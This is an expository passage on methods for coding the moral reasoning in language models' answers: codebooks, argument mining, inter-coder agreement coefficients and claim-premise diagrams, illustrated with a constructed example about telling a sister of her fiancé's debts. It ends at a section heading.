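# Coding the reasoning structure of language models' ethical arguments: annotation schemes, automated methods and their reliability

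## What is coded when a model argues about right and wrong

Language models answer moral questions with a verdict and usually with reasons for it. To study those reasons across hundreds or thousands of answers, researchers code them by assigning labels from a list to pieces of text according to stated rules. They can then count observations such as "this answer appeals to a promise", compare them between models and check them. The labels may name the kind of moral reason a model gives or mark which statement supports which.

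Most studies have concentrated on models' verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test language models' ethical competence, all but one of which scored verdicts. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and 27 judged the quality of the reasoning. Nearly all of those 27 relied on human readers, often with fairly limited checks, such as whether the text was consistent.

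### Two answers with the same verdict

The following example is constructed; no model produced it. A user has found out that his sister's fiancé is hiding debts from her. The user promised the fiancé to keep quiet, the couple are about to take out a mortgage, and the user asks whether to tell the sister. Answer A has five statements:

- A1: You should tell her.
- A2: She is about to sign a mortgage with him.
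- A3: If she signs without knowing, she could lose her savings.
- A4: You promised him to keep quiet.
- A5: But that promise does not cover a harm to someone else.

Answer B is shorter: you should tell her (B1), because family comes before a promise to an outsider (B2).

Both answers reach the same verdict, meaning the conclusion apart from any reasons. They also share a stance, which is the position for or against a chosen target. Both favour telling the sister, and both oppose "keeping the promise" if a researcher makes that the target instead. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the language, and both answers could easily be coded as neutral if they are written in the even tone of most chatbot advice.

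The difference appears when the case changes. Suppose the sister is not buying a house and has no money at risk. Then A2 and A3 are false, and nothing in Answer A speaks for telling her any more, while Answer B stands as it was. Or suppose that the woman is a colleague and not a sister: now Answer A survives and Answer B has lost its only reason. A researcher who recorded only verdict, stance and sentiment would have had no ground to expect the two models to part ways. (The prediction does assume that the stated reasons had some part in producing the verdict, which takes separate tests to establish.)

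Even sentiment and stance are only loosely related in social media posts. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a positive tone and a negative stance on Trump. In two datasets that *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) examined, more than half of the supportive posts used negative language.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well sentiment could stand in for stance. Annotators labelled more than 4,000 tweets for both, on five targets that included atheism and the legalization of abortion. To simulate a perfect sentiment detector, the researchers converted the human sentiment labels into stances, treating positive sentiment as either in favour or against, whichever scored better for each target. They used an F-score from 0 to 100, which balances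 the share of assigned labels that are right against the share of true cases found. Across all targets, the perfect detector scored 57.2, and a simple classifier trained on short sequences of words and letters scored 69.0. On abortion, the most plainly moral of the five topics, the perfect detector scored 41.3, while giving every tweet the most common label would have scored 40.3.

A stance label doesn't record a writer's reasons. In *Why are You Taking this Stance?*, Hasan and Ng (2014) treated classifying the reasons in online debates as a new task, separate from deciding which side a writer is on. Coders could use stance labels to capture reasons by making a possible reason the target. With "family loyalty" as the target, Answer B would count as in favour and Answer A as neither. But choosing such a target requires a list of possible reasons, so the coder is already coding reasons.

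### The parts of a moral argument

A claim is a statement that a text argues for, and a premise is a statement offered as a reason for or against a claim. A1, the verdict, is the main claim of Answer A, and A3 is a premise for it. A2 is a reason to believe A3, so A3 is a premise with respect to A1 and a claim with respect to A2. The label depends on a statement's place in the argument, so it can't be determined from the sentence alone. A4 is a premise against A1, and A5 counters A4.

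A premise usually counts as a reason for its claim because of a general assumption, called the warrant. The step from A3 to A1 needs a warrant such as "one should warn a person of a serious loss while she can still avoid it", which Answer A leaves unstated. Answer B states its general rule but leaves out the more particular assumption that the fiancé, who is about to marry into the family, counts as an outsider. Many readers who reject Answer B would probably do so because they reject this assumption. People leave such assumptions out because they seem obvious, but also, as Lawrence and Reed (2019) point out in *Argument Mining*, for rhetorical force or to hide a weak spot.

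A moral ground is the kind of moral reason given for a verdict. The ground is harm in A3, a promise in A4, and family loyalty in B2. A coder who records only the grounds will record "promise" for both answers, because both mention it. But in Answer A the promise is too limited in scope to cover this case, while in Answer B it applies but ranks below family loyalty.

Coders often borrow labels for moral grounds from three families of ethical theory: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Deontologists hold that some duties and prohibitions bind even when breaking them would bring a better outcome. For example, a promise binds simply because someone made it. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest or compassionate person would do.

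The families are harder to use as labels than they look, because different families can appeal to the same consideration. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) show this with harm in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. A utilitarian, the best-known sort of consequentialist, adds up harms across everyone affected. A follower of Kant, the classic deontologist, refuses to use people merely as means, whatever the total harm. A virtue ethicist asks how a compassionate agent would respond. All three care about harm, so a coder who marks A3 as consequentialist because it mentions a loss has inferred more than the text supports. B2 is also hard to classify, since a deontologist could call loyalty to family a special duty and a consequentialist could defend it as a rule that usually has good results.

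### Thinking trace, final answer, after-the-fact explanation

A model can give its reasons in three texts: a thinking trace, a final answer and an after-the-fact explanation. Reasoning models write the trace before they answer, and it may contain much that the answer omits. For instance, a trace behind Answer A might consider that the user could be wrong about the debts, and then drop the point. The final answer is what the user reads. A model gives an after-the-fact explanation once it has stated its verdict, typically because a researcher first asked for "tell" or "don't tell" and then asked why.

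The last two overlap more than their names suggest. Models write text in order, and Answer A opens with its verdict. If the model wrote no trace first, A2 to A5 are reasons for a verdict it had already written, as they would be if someone had asked for them in a second question. It is therefore worth recording whether the reasons came before or after the verdict, as well as which text they came from.

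*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test set of 1,000 moral scenarios with scoring criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, scores traces and final responses separately against the same criteria. It reports that, as of October 2025, models with openly released weights showed their actual traces, while closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series tended to show generated summaries. It treats these summaries as a kind of self-report and acknowledges that they are not strictly comparable to actual traces.

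The gap complicates coding. A summary of the reasoning behind Answer A might combine A2 and A3 into one sentence and omit the promise. The coder would then count one premise where the trace had three or four, and the omission could be due to the summarizer as much as to the model. A finding that one model weighs more considerations than another means little if the first shows a full trace and the second only a summary.

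After-the-fact explanations raise a different doubt, since a model that already has a verdict could find reasons for it regardless of how the verdict was reached. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that tested whether a model's justifications were actually the basis for its verdicts.

### Two traditions of coding

Qualitative content analysis developed in the social sciences, where researchers use it on interviews, newspapers and open-ended survey answers. They draw up categories from a theory or a first reading of the material, then define them in a codebook, a document with rules and examples for each label. Two or more people code the same texts independently and calculate how far they agree. This tradition contributes care about what labels mean to the study of moral reasoning. "Loyalty" has no reliable keyword, and B2 doesn't contain the word, so someone has to decide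 what counts as loyalty, write the decision down and check whether a second person can follow it.

Argument mining comes from natural language processing. Lawrence and Reed define it as the automatic identification and extraction of the structure of inference and reasoning in natural language. They contrast it with sentiment analysis, which shows what opinions people hold but not why. Argument mining identifies which statements support or attack others, and where an unstated assumption fills a gap. It could also make it possible to analyze many more arguments than people can map by hand, which is very slow. One set of hand-drawn maps, covering the debate on whether computers can think, took more than 7,000 hours.

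Language models now do much of the work of argument mining. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Argument Mining*, report that even the best systems have trouble with links that span paragraphs or depend on implicit premises, and that models asked to judge arguments still favour fluent ones with weak logic. Both weaknesses matter for moral advice, which tends to be fluent and to leave its warrants unstated.

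Applied to the sister example, the different kinds of record come out as follows.

| What the researcher records | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Tell her | Tell her |
| Stance on telling | In favour | In favour |
| Sentiment | Neutral | Neutral |
| Moral grounds (content analysis) | Harm, promise | Family loyalty, promise |
| Links (argument mining) | A2 supports A3; A3 supports A1; A4 counts against A1; A5 answers A4 | B2 supports B1 |

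### Measuring values and measuring reasoning

Researchers who speak of a model's "moral reasoning" may mean the values it favours, or they may mean how it gets from premises to a verdict. Kierans and colleagues call these the moral value problem and the moral norm problem, and give each a formal statement. In the value problem, the task is to predict, for a moral question $q$ and a population $\pi$, the distribution of judgments $j$ that the population would produce:

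$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

The norm problem is to take a question $q$ and an ethical theory $T$ and produce a judgment $j$ and a justification $r$ that validly derives $j$ from the principles of $T$ applied to the morally relevant features of $q$.

How closely a model's answers match people's judgments is separate from how well it reasons. If 70 per cent of people would tell the sister, a model that outputs "tell her" in 70 runs out of 100 matches the population even if it gives no reasons. Another model might derive faultlessly from a strict principle of promise-keeping that the user should stay silent, which is the minority answer.

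Kierans and colleagues think researchers often confuse moral values with moral reasoning because the tools for measuring values are so convenient. Their main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, with dimensions such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. A tool based on it would distinguish the answers in the sister example better than a verdict count, since Answer A would register under care and Answer B under loyalty. But it would not show whether loyalty leads to the verdict, since loyalty to family could equally mean not wrecking a sister's engagement. Kierans and colleagues find this confusion in the LLM Ethics Benchmark of 2025, which defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but scores models by their pattern of foundations.

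Their own definition requires a theory $T$, but ordinary moral advice seldom names one, and neither Answer A nor Answer B does. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) uses a looser account, in which a reasoner identifies relevant facts, turns them into moral considerations, weighs the considerations "with principles or without principles", and recommends an action that fits the weighing. Answer A fits this account quite closely: A2 is a fact, A3 turns it into a consideration, A4 and A5 do the weighing, and A1 is the recommendation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) adds the ability to notice missing information. Answers A and B both fail to do this, since neither asks whether the sister already knows.

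The user in the example also picked out some of the relevant features for the model by mentioning the mortgage and the promise. A premise that a model copied from the question is weaker evidence of reasoning than one it had to find. When Kilov and colleagues wrote scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at identifying them.

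A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, even when its answer is as orderly as answer A. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes the argument of Haas and colleagues (2026), who call this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Coding a single answer cannot rule out imitation, but coding the same model's reasons across altered versions of a case can at least reveal instability.

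Researchers can study a model's moral reasoning separately from its values by giving it part of an argument and asking for the rest. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the three families of theory and wrote out their premises and conclusions. They then asked twelve models to recover the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion, without asking whether the models agreed with the argument. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on an F-score that runs from 0 to 1. The grader was another model, which agreed only moderately with a human rater.

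A good part of the apparent weakness in reasoning behind those low scores was a mismatch of format. Models often gave three to six conclusions where the answer key had one. When a prompt for recovering premises stated how many to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models gained about as much. The researchers had at first suspected that models were refusing to engage with theories they had learned to push back on, but they read Claude Opus 4.5's thinking traces and found no sign of this.

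Another check by Kierans and colleagues makes even the higher scores harder to interpret. When they removed the source passage and left only the premises, scores barely fell and often rose. They attribute this to the models already knowing these textbook arguments. If so, the test partly measures memory, and they accept that a good score does not show that a model can apply a theory to a new case.

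## Writing a codebook and measuring agreement between coders

To write and test a codebook, researchers usually first choose the unit of coding, then draft the codes, pilot and revise them, have people code independently, calculate the coders' agreement, and settle disagreements.

### Units, codes and the pilot

The unit of coding is the stretch of text that receives a label. The whole answer is enough for finding out which moral grounds a model mentions, but studying how the model weighs them requires smaller units. In Answer A of the sister example, the promise appears in A4 as a reason to keep quiet and in A5 as something that doesn't cover the case.

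Small units have two drawbacks. Most codes will be absent from most units, which lowers some agreement figures, and someone has to decide where each unit starts and stops. If the coders decide this themselves, the researcher should measure their agreement on the boundaries too. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio (2008) note that people who divide up a text tend to agree on the bulk of each segment but disagree about exactly where it begins and ends.

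The first draft of the codes can come from theory or from a sample of answers. A researcher who starts from theory adopts an existing list, such as the moral foundations. This makes the results comparable with other studies, but the list may omit some of the reasons that models give. A researcher who starts from a sample reads perhaps fifty answers, writes down each reason in plain words and groups the similar ones. The resulting list fits that sample but may fit other answers less well, so many projects combine the two approaches.

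The draft must also specify whether a unit can receive more than one code. Researchers who label utterances in dialogue have struggled with this, because one utterance can both answer a question and show that the speaker understood it. According to Artstein and Poesio, agreement was fairly low when coders could mark each function separately, and many researchers went back to lists that force a single choice. Forcing a single choice among moral grounds would lose information. B2 ("family comes before a promise to an outsider"), for example, involves both family loyalty and a promise.

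Pilot coding shows which parts of a draft codebook need revision. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) coded German texts for moralizations, passages that invoke a moral value to support a demand. Six annotators first practised on 200 items. The researchers looked for categories and examples that caused trouble, then added examples and special-case rules to the manual before full coding began.

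### An entry for "appeal to a promise"

A complete entry could look like this.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The statement treats the fact that someone gave their word as a reason for or against an option. |
| Unit | One statement, read with the whole answer in view. An answer gets the code if any of its statements does. |
| Inclusion rule | Code the statement if it gives a promise some weight, even if something else outweighs it. Other wordings count, such as "you gave him your word". |
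| Exclusion rule | Do not code a statement that only retells the user's story, that advises making a new promise, or that mentions only the bad effects of breaking one. For bad effects, use "harm". |
| Clear case | B2, "family comes before a promise to an outsider". Code family loyalty as well. |
| Clear non-case | "If he finds out, he will be badly hurt." Code harm only. |
| Borderline case | A5, "But that promise does not cover a harm to someone else". Do not code it, because it denies that the promise counts here. Do code A4, "You promised him to keep quiet": the "But" in A5 shows that A4 stood as a reason against telling. |

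A coder could reasonably defend the opposite ruling on A5, since someone who limits a promise is still reasoning about promises. Either ruling would work if every coder followed it. When coders code each statement separately, Answer A contains one appeal to a promise under this entry and two under the opposite ruling. The ruling makes no difference when they code the answer as a whole, because A4 already receives the code.

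A4 has a note because it repeats a fact from the user's question. A coder who saw A4 alone would apply the exclusion rule and leave it out.

### Independent coding and the settling of disputes

Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis, set the strictest rules for this stage. As Artstein and Poesio summarize them, a test of agreement needs three or more coders, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Agreement therefore can't be measured on the pilot answers, because the coders have already discussed them and the instructions have changed. A researcher who rewrites a codebook entry halfway through has to test it again on fresh answers.

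In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had annotators label tweets with up to three moral categories and highlight the words behind each label. Two people coded each Portuguese tweet, and a round of discussion then cleared up some misunderstandings and raised the agreement scores. The discussion probably improved the labels, but the higher scores don't measure how well two new coders would agree using only the guide. The English, Italian and Persian tweets had one annotator per language, so the usual agreement measures don't apply to them.

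Experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know what the project is looking for, not because the instructions are clear. Becker and colleagues gave five people the same detailed instructions and the same 150 passages. Two student assistants with a few months' experience marked 23 to 24 per cent as moralizations, while three experts averaged 38 per cent and agreed with one another more than the students did. The researchers think people detect a wider range of moralizations as they become familiar with the project, because the everyday notion of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition. If so, the instructions left out part of the definition, and another team using them would probably get figures closer to the students'.

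The last step is to settle disagreements between coders. In the first stage of the German project, two annotators independently decided whether each passage was a moralization, and an expert ruled on the cases where they differed. The settled labels become the reference annotation, but agreement has to be calculated from the coders' original labels.

Reviewers should also look at passages where coders marked nothing. When three experts on the German project reread the test passages labelled as not moralizing, they found 278 more moralizations.

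High agreement doesn't make the labels correct, because coders can share a misreading. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that tight deadlines may raise agreement because hurried coders fall back on superficial judgments.

### Coefficients for single labels

Percentage agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because some agreement comes from chance. Two coders who pick labels at random will agree half the time if there are two labels and a third of the time if there are three.

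Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

where $p_{1k}$ is the share of units to which the first coder gave label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the second coder's share. The denominator is the most that coders could achieve beyond chance, and the numerator is what they did achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse. It suits two coders who each give one label to every unit.

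Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more coders by counting agreeing pairs. If $n$ coders label unit $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the agreement on that unit is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

Suppose two of three coders find an appeal to a promise in an answer and the third doesn't. One of the three pairs of coders agrees, so $P_i = 1/3$. The average of $P_i$ over all units replaces $P_o$. Chance agreement is $P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$ among all coders' labels combined. Every unit needs the same number of labels.

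Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different coders gave to the same unit, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For ordered codes, such as stages of development, the researcher can assign larger distances to labels that are further apart. Weighted kappa does the same for two coders. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing or coders did unequal amounts of work. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out that this makes it practical for crowdsourced coding.

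James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two coders with no missing labels. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that it is closer to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools both coders' labels before estimating chance agreement. In practice, pi and kappa usually differ very little. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with 70 per cent raw agreement, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348.

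### When one label is rare

Suppose two coders read 100 answers and mark whether each appeals to harm. They agree on 88 answers in both cases below. Nearly every answer appeals to harm in the first case, and about half do in the second.

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Only coder 1 "yes" | Only coder 2 "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 85 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 0.27 |
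| Even | 44 | 44 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 0.76 |

In the skewed case each coder says "yes" 91 times and "no" 9 times. Chance agreement is therefore $0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.836$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

In the even case, each coder says "yes" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is $0.38/0.5 = 0.76$. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.27 in the skewed case, so switching to it doesn't help.

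It can seem unfair that the same number of disagreements gives such different results. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. Reliable coders must be able to tell the labels apart, and when one label is very common, they can reach high agreement without reading closely. For two labels and coders with matching totals, they show that kappa can be rewritten as

$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

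where $\delta$ is the share of units that both coders give the rare label and $\varepsilon$ is half the share on which they disagree. With $\delta = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the first term is one third and the second is about 0.07. The first term does most of the work, and it has a plain meaning: of the nine answers in which one coder found no appeal to harm, the other coder agreed on three.

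Some coefficients avoid the drop. Prevalence-adjusted kappa, which Becker and colleagues report alongside Fleiss' kappa, is $2P_o - 1$ for two labels, so it is 0.76 in both cases. Gwet's AC1, which James lists as less sensitive to imbalance, estimates chance agreement as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of "yes", and is 0.86 in the skewed case. These figures are reasonable if the study is about how often models appeal to harm. They would mislead a reader interested in the answers that don't, because the coders rarely agreed on which answers those were. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they need.

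A larger sample makes the estimate steadier. Krippendorff recommends that each label be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance alone. In the skewed case, "no" would produce $0.09^2 \times 100 = 0.81$, so the researcher would need about 620 answers to reach five. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly -0.03 to 0.57 in the skewed case and 0.63 to 0.89 in the even one.

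The unit of coding can create the same problem. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders divide a text of 50 utterances. When they mark only broad segments, they disagree on two utterances and the coefficient is 0.65. When they mark fine units, they disagree on six, but the coefficient rises to 0.75 because boundaries are no longer rare.

### Several labels and stretches of text

If an answer can have several moral grounds, all-or-nothing matching is too harsh. Jaccard overlap divides the number of labels that two coders share by the number that either of them used. Suppose one coder gives an answer {harm, promise} and the other gives {harm, beneficence}, where beneficence means doing good to others. They share one label out of three:

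$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha does, and a researcher can use $1 - J$ as its distance. The choice of distance affects alpha. The same two codings are 2/3 apart under Jaccard but 1/2 apart under Dice, another way to compare sets, so an alpha for sets of labels means little unless the paper names the distance. Treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and reporting a kappa for each also helps, because average agreement can be good even when coders apply one label inconsistently.

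F1 is common when coders highlight text. One coder's highlights serve as the reference. Precision is the share of the other coder's highlights that match the reference, recall is the share of the reference that the other coder found, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Swapping the coders swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. F1 depends heavily on what counts as a match. When one coder highlights "You promised him to keep quiet" and the other only "promised him", F1 is 0 if the highlights must match exactly. Counting the words they share instead gives an F1 of 0.5, since precision is 1 and recall is 1/3.

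Krippendorff's version of alpha for text spans, written $\alpha_U$, gives partial credit and corrects for chance. When two highlights overlap, the disagreement is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that only one coder highlighted. In this example, one word is left over at the start and three at the end, so the disagreement is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. If the second coder had highlighted nothing, it would be the square of the whole length, $6^2 = 36$. The method only works if a coder's own highlights never overlap, so it can't handle a premise highlighted inside a longer premise and fits moral grounds better than nested arguments.

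| Kind of coding | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One label per unit, two coders | Cohen's kappa |
| One label per unit, three or more coders, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing labels or changing coders | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered codes | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Several labels per unit | Jaccard overlap, or alpha with a Jaccard distance |
| Highlighted text | F1, or $\alpha_U$ |
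| Numerical ratings | Intraclass correlation (explained below) |

### How much agreement is enough

Two sets of thresholds for agreement are widely used. Landis and Koch's 1977 thresholds are best known in medicine: 0.2 to 0.4 is fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and anything above that almost perfect. Krippendorff's 1980 thresholds are stricter. Above 0.8 is good, and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. He later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard.

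A kappa of 0.65 is thus "substantial" by one convention and too low for tentative conclusions by the other. Neither convention is based on how much a given amount of disagreement damages a finding. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and say that a decade of experience in their field hadn't settled it. The coders disagreed equally often in the skewed and even cases above, but the two cases fall on different sides of Krippendorff's lower threshold.

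The use of the codes is a better guide. If one model appeals to promises in 60 per cent of its answers and another in 20 per cent, moderately noisy coding is unlikely to reverse the order, provided the errors fall on both models alike. A gap of three points could easily come from the coding. (Researchers can also correct their results for coder error, to some extent.)

### Inconsistent coders and inconsistent models

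When a model answers the same question twice, the codes for the two answers may differ because the model gave different reasons or because the coder labelled the same reasons inconsistently. It is impossible to tell which from the codes alone. Suppose a model appeals to a promise in every answer, and a coder misses the appeal at random in 10 per cent of readings. The codes will then differ in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ per cent of pairs of answers, even though the model made the same appeal each time.

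To separate variation in the model's answers from variation in the coding, researchers need to collect several answers to the same prompt and code answers more than once. Differences between two codings of the same answer can only come from the coding. If codings of different answers to the same prompt differ more often than that, the excess comes from the model.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 short descriptions of moral violations to GPT-4, DeepSeek V-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and Claude, in versions that have all since been superseded. Each model went through the set five times, rating how wrong each act was on a five-point scale and justifying each rating in a sentence. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences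 between the items. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Cronbach's alpha was much higher, at 0.84 to 0.94, but it describes the average of five runs, and a user normally sees only one.

Stability between runs varied a lot by topic. On violations of loyalty, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.57 for Claude. On sanctity, which concerns purity and degradation, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. Part of this difference may have a cause similar to the prevalence problem. The models rated most loyalty violations as only mildly wrong, and when items barely differ, small shifts between runs make up a large share of the variation. Item order also changed between runs, so the figures combine random variation with any effect of order.

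Oliver and colleagues calculated both coefficients on the wrongness ratings, although the abstract presents the study as a test of whether models' *explanations* are stable. A program using word lists and a trained classifier labelled the justifications, and the paper doesn't report how often those labels changed between runs. Human coders checked one another, with kappas from 0.64 to 0.93, but on a different set of texts, in which the models described their own religion, politics and personality. The study is decent evidence about how stable these models' ratings were, but it doesn't establish how stable their reasons were.

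### Is disagreement on moral codes an error?

Krippendorff's tradition treats disagreement as a fault. If trained coders can't reproduce each other's labels, either some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't fit the material, and different coders may produce different findings. There is a good argument for this view when coding moral reasons in a text, because whether Answer A appeals to a promise depends on the answer, not on the coder's own values. Two coders who disagree about how much promises matter should still give the same label, and if they don't, the codebook needs another rule. Becker and colleagues likewise trained their annotators to attend to the language and not to whether they agreed with it.

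Others regard some of the disagreement as a finding. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, from signal, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to do the task. On this view, researchers should fix the sources of noise and record the signal, and a majority vote discards information about how people read moral language. James suggests keeping the full distribution of labels for subjective tasks and reporting it next to the agreement coefficient.

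*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) applies this to tweets that 23 trained annotators coded for moral foundations. Agreement was low, and the paper concludes that simple ways of merging the labels may be inadequate. It also keeps "virtue" and "vice" separate for each foundation to study cases where annotators see opposite moral meanings in the same text. In the sister example, for instance, one coder might read the advice to tell her as loyalty to a sister and another as betrayal of a confidence.

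Low agreement alone doesn't show that coders hold different moral outlooks. In the same data, only about 14 per cent of the labels for the authority foundation marked it as present, and that rarity would itself lower the agreement coefficient. Better evidence would link the disagreement to a characteristic of the coders. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of public "cancelling", took a step towards this by giving annotators a moral foundations questionnaire and grouping them by their scores. It found no significant relationship between those scores and the annotators' gender, age or stakeholder type, so recording demographics would have been a poor substitute for asking about their values.

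In a separate chapter on annotator agreement, Artstein argues for using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a scheme, because one overall coefficient can hide hard items, complex labels and differences between annotators. Exploring disagreement this way, one code at a time, could settle much of the dispute. Disagreement is noise if a coder labels the same answers differently on a second reading, and it came from an unclear codebook if a clearer rule removes it. It is worth keeping when coders understand the rule, repeat their own choices and still differ. This last kind will probably be rare for "appeal to a promise" and more common for codes such as "betrayal", which require the coder to make a moral judgment. Researchers can only make these checks if they store each coder's original labels along with the settled ones.

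## Dividing a text into claims, premises and links

A list of moral grounds shows that Answer A mentions harm and a promise, but not how either bears on the verdict. To record that, annotators diagram the text. They divide it into segments, set aside those that aren't part of the argument, label the rest as claims or premises, and draw support and attack links between them.

### From sentences to links

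A segment should contain one statement that can be a reason or be given one. Sentences are often too long for this. If a model ran A4 and A5 together as "You promised him to keep quiet, but that promise does not cover a harm to someone else", the sentence would contain both a reason to keep quiet and an objection to that reason. Cutting at every phrase would make some segments too short, since "without knowing" in A3 isn't a reason by itself. Peldszus and Stede (2016), in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, segmented 112 short German texts on questions such as whether Germany should introduce the death penalty. They split off subordinate clauses but kept restrictive relative clauses (such as "who hides debts" in "a man who hides debts") inside the larger segment.

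Chatbot advice contains many segments that aren't part of the argument. For example, deleting "I'm sorry you're in this position" doesn't weaken the case for telling the sister. "This is a difficult situation" is harder to classify, because a reader could take it as conceding that the promise has some weight. One workable rule is to keep a segment only if deleting it would weaken the support for a claim or the opposition to it.

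Since the labels "claim" and "premise" depend on the links, annotators need a starting point. In *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013), annotators first identified the central claim, then decided whether each segment belonged to the writer's side or an imagined opponent's, and finally decided its function in the argument.

Premises are convergent when each would count as a reason without the other. If Answer A added that the sister has asked her brother to be frank about her fiancé, that would be a reason to tell her with or without a mortgage. Linked premises support the claim only in combination. In a chain, one premise supports another, which supports the claim. The terms are easy to mix up. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) defines convergent premises as independent, but one of its captions uses the word for premises that "jointly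 support or attack a conclusion".

Someone can attack an argument by rebutting a statement in it, which means denying the statement, or by undercutting it, which means accepting the statement but denying that the conclusion follows. Pirozelli and colleagues use the example "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Replying that the lawn isn't wet rebuts the premise, while replying that the sprinkler ran overnight undercuts the inference. Similarly, "You never promised him anything" would rebut A4. A5 undercuts A4 because it accepts that the promise was made but denies that it is a reason for silence here.

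Conceding an objection and then undercutting it is common in the microtexts. Of their 576 segments, 171 are attacks, and 63 of those are undercuts. In nearly all of the undercuts, the writer is responding to an objection they have just raised. Only 21 segments are marked as linked premises.

### Two diagrams of the same answer

Two different diagrams of Answer A are defensible. One annotator might draw A2 and A3 as jointly supporting A1, A4 as attacking A1, and A5 as undercutting that attack. Another might agree about A4 and A5 but draw a chain in which A2 supports A3 and only A3 supports A1. The choice depends on how they read A3, "If she signs without knowing, she could lose her savings". It supports A1 only together with A2, the fact that she is about to sign, if they read it as a conditional, but if they read it as a forecast that she may lose her savings, it is a claim in its own right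 and A2 is the evidence for it.

How well the two annotators agree depends on what the researcher compares.

| What is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Main claim, support or attack | 5 of 5 statements |
| The target of each statement | 4 of 5 statements |
| The target, and whether premises are linked | 3 of 5 statements |
| Presence of a link in each ordered pair of statements | 18 of 20 pairs (kappa 0.69) |

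In the last row, each annotator draws four links, and they have three in common (counting A5 as linked to A4). Kappa is well below the raw agreement of 90 per cent because links are rare.

Disagreement about links can also cause disagreement about labels. The best-known corpus in the field, Stab and Gurevych's 402 persuasive student essays, distinguishes major claims, claims and premises. To compare their diagrams with it, Pirozelli and colleagues treat the top statement as the major claim, anything directly under it as a claim, and everything lower as a premise. A2 is therefore a claim in the linked diagram but a premise in the chain.

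The dispute hardly matters for some purposes, such as counting the independent reasons Answer A gives for telling her, because both diagrams show one. If an annotator drew A2 and A3 as convergent, the count would rise to two, and preventing that error should be a codebook's highest priority.

### How far people agree

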